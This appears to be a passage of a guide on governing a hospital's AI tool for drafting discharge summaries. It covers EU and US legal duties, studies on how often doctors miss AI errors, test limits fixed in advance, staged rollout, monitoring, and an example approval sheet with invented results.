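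The heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that these duties were generally due to start in August 2026 but have been postponed. They will start in December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and access to essential services, a list that does not include drafting clinical notes. A documentation tool would normally become high-risk only as a medical device that needs certification by an outside body, in which case the duties start in August 2028. Hospitals that deploy high-risk systems will then have to keep the system's logs for at least six months. They can still delete chats after 30 days if the logs record accounts and times without patient text.

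Under the amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), employers must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they don't have to guarantee any particular level. Bonn's compulsory course therefore goes further than the law requires.

A new Article 4a lets deployers process sensitive data, such as ethnicity and health records, where this is strictly necessary to find and correct harmful bias, though it does not require them to test for bias. The hospital must show that synthetic or anonymized data would not be enough, protect the sensitive data with measures such as pseudonyms, and delete it afterwards. No other party may receive or access the data, which is easier to ensure with a locally run model than with an outside service.

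Anyone who turns another provider's system into a high-risk one becomes its new provider. The law also requires the original provider to share documentation and known failure modes with them, unless it has clearly stated that the system should not be put to high-risk use. A hospital that lets its drafting tool recommend treatment could therefore take on a provider's duties without help from the model's developer.

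#### When a drafting tool is a medical device

In the EU, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for purposes such as diagnosing, monitoring or treating disease in individual patients. Copying the doctor's instruction to test Engel's blood a week after discharge is documentation, but a model that proposes her new warfarin dose is helping to treat her. Software that informs treatment decisions usually needs certification by an outside body. EU law has lighter rules for devices that hospitals build for their own use if, among other conditions, there is no equivalent product on the market.

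US law does not count electronic record functions as medical devices as long as they do not interpret records for diagnosis or treatment. In its guidance, NHS England treats a scribe that summarizes with generative AI as likely to be a medical device, which needs at least class 1 registration with the British regulator. It also expects the hospital to complete its own clinical safety assessment. The same drafting tool could therefore be a medical device in England but not in the United States. Staff should write down the tool's intended use and check it whenever somebody adds a feature.

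#### US rules on discrimination and transparency

Since May 2025, a rule under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act has required health providers that receive federal funds to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use traits such as race or sex to support care decisions, and to reduce the resulting risk of discrimination. It is debatable whether a drafting tool supports care decisions, but family doctors act on the summaries it writes. A hospital that has run paired-record tests has good evidence of its efforts, whether or not the rule covers the tool.

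According to KFF's *HHS's Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026), the health department this year stopped using disparate impact (unequal effects without proof of intent) to determine discrimination under Title VI, the civil rights law on race, color and national origin. A model that unintentionally writes worse notes about Black patients would be harder to challenge under that law.

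Developers of certified record software have had to disclose 31 facts about any predictive tool they supply, including its funding, training data and known limits. A rule known as HTI-5 ends that requirement and the developers' duty to manage the tools' risks. It takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*.

The government reasoned that clinicians rarely opened these disclosures. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) objects that the real readers were hospitals' procurement and safety teams, who now have to demand the information by contract. A hospital that installs an open-weight model itself often has no such contract, but it can still use the old disclosure list as a questionnaire and record which answers the developer has never published.

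### How far a doctor's review can be trusted

A doctor signs every summary, but experiments suggest that she will catch only some of the errors that testing missed. In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care doctors AI-drafted replies to 18 invented patient messages. Four of the drafts contained errors. The doctors missed about two-thirds of the errors on average, and they sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited.

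Experience helps clinicians resist wrong AI suggestions, but not enough. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists chose the right rating 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%.

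These were small simulations, and neither involved discharge summaries. A summary of a long stay may well be harder to check than a message. In *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, Patil, Karabacak and colleagues (2026) list errors that a hasty review can overlook, including missing negative findings, invented details and events in the wrong order.

Suppose 4% of drafts contain a major error and the hospital discharges 100 patients a day. If doctors miss two-thirds of the errors, about 80 faulty summaries a month enter the record, compared with 12 if they miss a tenth. During the compulsory course, the hospital can estimate the share its own doctors miss by giving them drafts about invented patients, some with a wrong dose, a missing follow-up test or confidential information about a relative. Review is even less effective against bias. The drafts therefore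 have to meet the hospital's limits before anyone corrects them.

### Limits fixed before the test

If a team chooses its error limit after seeing its system's error rate, the system will nearly always pass. The approvers should therefore agree in writing, before the test, on the limits, the number of notes, the definition of a major error and who marks the notes. Clinicians should mark a sample of doctors' own notes in the same way, since those also contain errors and are the alternative to using the system.

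The limit should apply to the upper 95% confidence bound, not the observed rate. To show that fewer than 2% of drafts disclose a relative's irrelevant private details, staff need to review about 150 drafts if they find no leaks, 240 if they find one, or 315 if they find two. A team that reads 50 drafts and finds no leaks has shown only that the rate is below about 6%.

The same rule applies to bias. The heart failure gap that remained under the hospital's new prompt was not statistically significant, but its 95% interval reached 2.2 points. If the approvers had set a limit of 2 points, the test would not have shown that the gap was small enough. With the same error rates, the hospital would need about 2,150 pairs instead of 1,500 to bring the interval within that limit.

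### A rollout in stages

| Stage | Who sees the drafts | What staff check |
|---|---|---|
| Silent test | Only the people marking them | Drafts against the record and the notes that doctors wrote for the same patients |
| Two wards | Volunteers who have finished the course | Every signed summary, by a second clinician |
| Several wards, including nights and weekends | All trained doctors there | A weekly random sample, with results for each ward |
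| Whole hospital | All trained doctors | A weekly random sample, with extra notes from small patient groups |

Each stage should begin only when the previous one has met its limits. Patil and colleagues call for silent testing before higher-risk uses such as triage or medication dosing. They class drafted documentation as lower risk, but they rate support for checking medication lists as one step riskier, and a discharge summary contains such a list. A silent test costs little on a hospital's own server, but the drafts it produces are still patient data and need a deletion date.

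Before the second stage, the hospital should name a person who can switch the system off without a meeting, and should keep the previous version ready to restore.

### Checking signed notes

Monitoring cannot depend on users volunteering their opinions. At the Brussels hospital, feedback fell away after the pilot.

A weekly random sample works better. Suppose two clinicians check 50 signed summaries a week, the accepted rate of major errors is 2%, and four or more faulty summaries trigger an investigation. At the accepted rate, a false alarm occurs about once a year. If the rate rises to 8%, 57% of weekly samples trigger an investigation, so the hospital will probably detect the rise within two weeks. At 4%, only one weekly sample in seven does, so staff should also compare quarterly totals. Over 13 weeks, they would expect 13 faulty summaries at 2% and 26 at 4%.

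Software can compare every draft with the signed version. Facts that doctors add suggest that the draft left something out, and sentences they delete suggest that it contained unsupported statements or private details. Medicare's trial of AI-assisted approval for treatments shows the value of such a record. In Texas, according to Nonalgorithmic, the system approved 62% of requests and the approval rate after human review was 84%, a difference that became public only because the government had kept records that could be obtained through a lawsuit.

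Fewer edits can mean better drafts or less careful review by doctors. The weekly sample helps to distinguish the two. If doctors edit less while errors in signed notes become more common, their review is getting weaker. In a hospital with Bonn's works council agreement, staff should report these figures by ward and software version, without clinicians' names.

Complaints can reveal errors that sampling misses. A family doctor may notice that a summary never mentioned a blood test, and a daughter may find her own medical history in her mother's letter. Staff should record which model and prompt produced the draft, then search other notes from the same version for the same error. A month without complaints is weak evidence that the notes are accurate, because many patients never read their summaries.

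### When to test again

Small technical changes can alter a model's behavior. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Schema Enforcement and Structured-Output Stability in Locally Deployed LLMs*, ran three small open-weight models on 70 admission notes from a Taiwanese hospital and required answers in a fixed format that software could read. When they moved one Llama 3 model's instructions from the system message to the user's message, first answers that the software could not read rose from 12 of 700 (1.7%) to 55 of 700 (7.9%).

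Software that forced the models to follow the format eliminated these failures. The models still differed in how much they wrote and how many numbers they kept from the source. Yang and colleagues did not have clinicians judge the content, so a correctly formatted note in their study could still contain a wrong dose.

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model, or fewer bits per parameter | Every test |
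| Fine-tuning on patient notes | Every test, plus the memorization audit |
| Prompt or message format | Error counts, private details, paired records |
| Serving software | Server tests and a fixed set of drafts; the rest if the drafts change |
| New document types in the prompt | Access checks, private details, error counts |
| New ward or specialty | Error counts on that ward's notes |

### A completed approval sheet

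Suppose Engel's hospital is in Germany and has finished its silent test. The hospital's sheet begins with a description of the system, based partly on the old US disclosure list, which included intended use, uses outside the tool's scope, training data and use of demographic data (HIMSS, *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet*, 2024). All the results below are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Open-weight model with 27 billion parameters at 8 bits; prompt version 6; vLLM 0.28.0 |
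| Permitted use | Drafting discharge summaries from the patient's own record, for a doctor to check and sign |
| Prohibited use | Suggesting diagnoses, doses or treatment |
| Training data | No hospital notes; the developer has not published a full list of its sources |
| Demographic data in the prompt | Age and sex; software removes the name and ethnicity |
| Legal status | Not a medical device for the permitted use; provider or deployer role under legal review |

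The second part sets each result against the limit that the approvers had fixed:

| Test | Limit | Result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Privacy** | | | |
| Server and access tests | All 14 passed | 14 passed | Met |
| Deletion of chats and backups | Within 30 days in total | Chats after 20 days, backups 10 days later | Met |
| Memorization audit | Required if the hospital trains the model | No training | Not needed |
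| Drafts with a relative's irrelevant private details | Below 2% | 1 of 240; upper bound 2.0% | Met, narrowly |
| Relevant facts about relatives kept | At least 85% | 93 of 100; lower bound 87% | Met |
| **Accuracy and bias** | | | |
| Drafts with an unsupported statement | Below 8% | 54 of 900 (6%); upper bound 7.5% | Met |
| Heart failure missing, women compared with men | Gap below 2 points | 0.8 points; interval −0.6 to 2.2 | Not shown |
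| Major errors, patients with an interpreter compared with others | Gap below 3 points | 120 of 745 interpreter notes collected | Not shown |
| Ethnicity | Gap below 2 points | Not tested; Article 4a record in preparation | Not shown |

The approvers allow the system on two wards for six months. Software must warn the doctor whenever the record lists heart failure and the draft doesn't. For patients who need an interpreter, the system writes drafts that doctors don't see, and doctors write the summaries themselves, so the hospital can collect the missing notes without exposing these patients to an untested tool. The ethnicity test must be complete before any other ward joins. If four notes in a weekly sample of 50 are faulty, or one leak to another patient's file is confirmed, drafting stops until the patient safety lead has found the cause.

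The directors, data protection officer, information security officer, works council, compliance department and patient safety lead sign the approval sheet. The approval covers only the versions named on the sheet and lapses if anyone changes the model, the prompt or the serving software without repeating the required tests.
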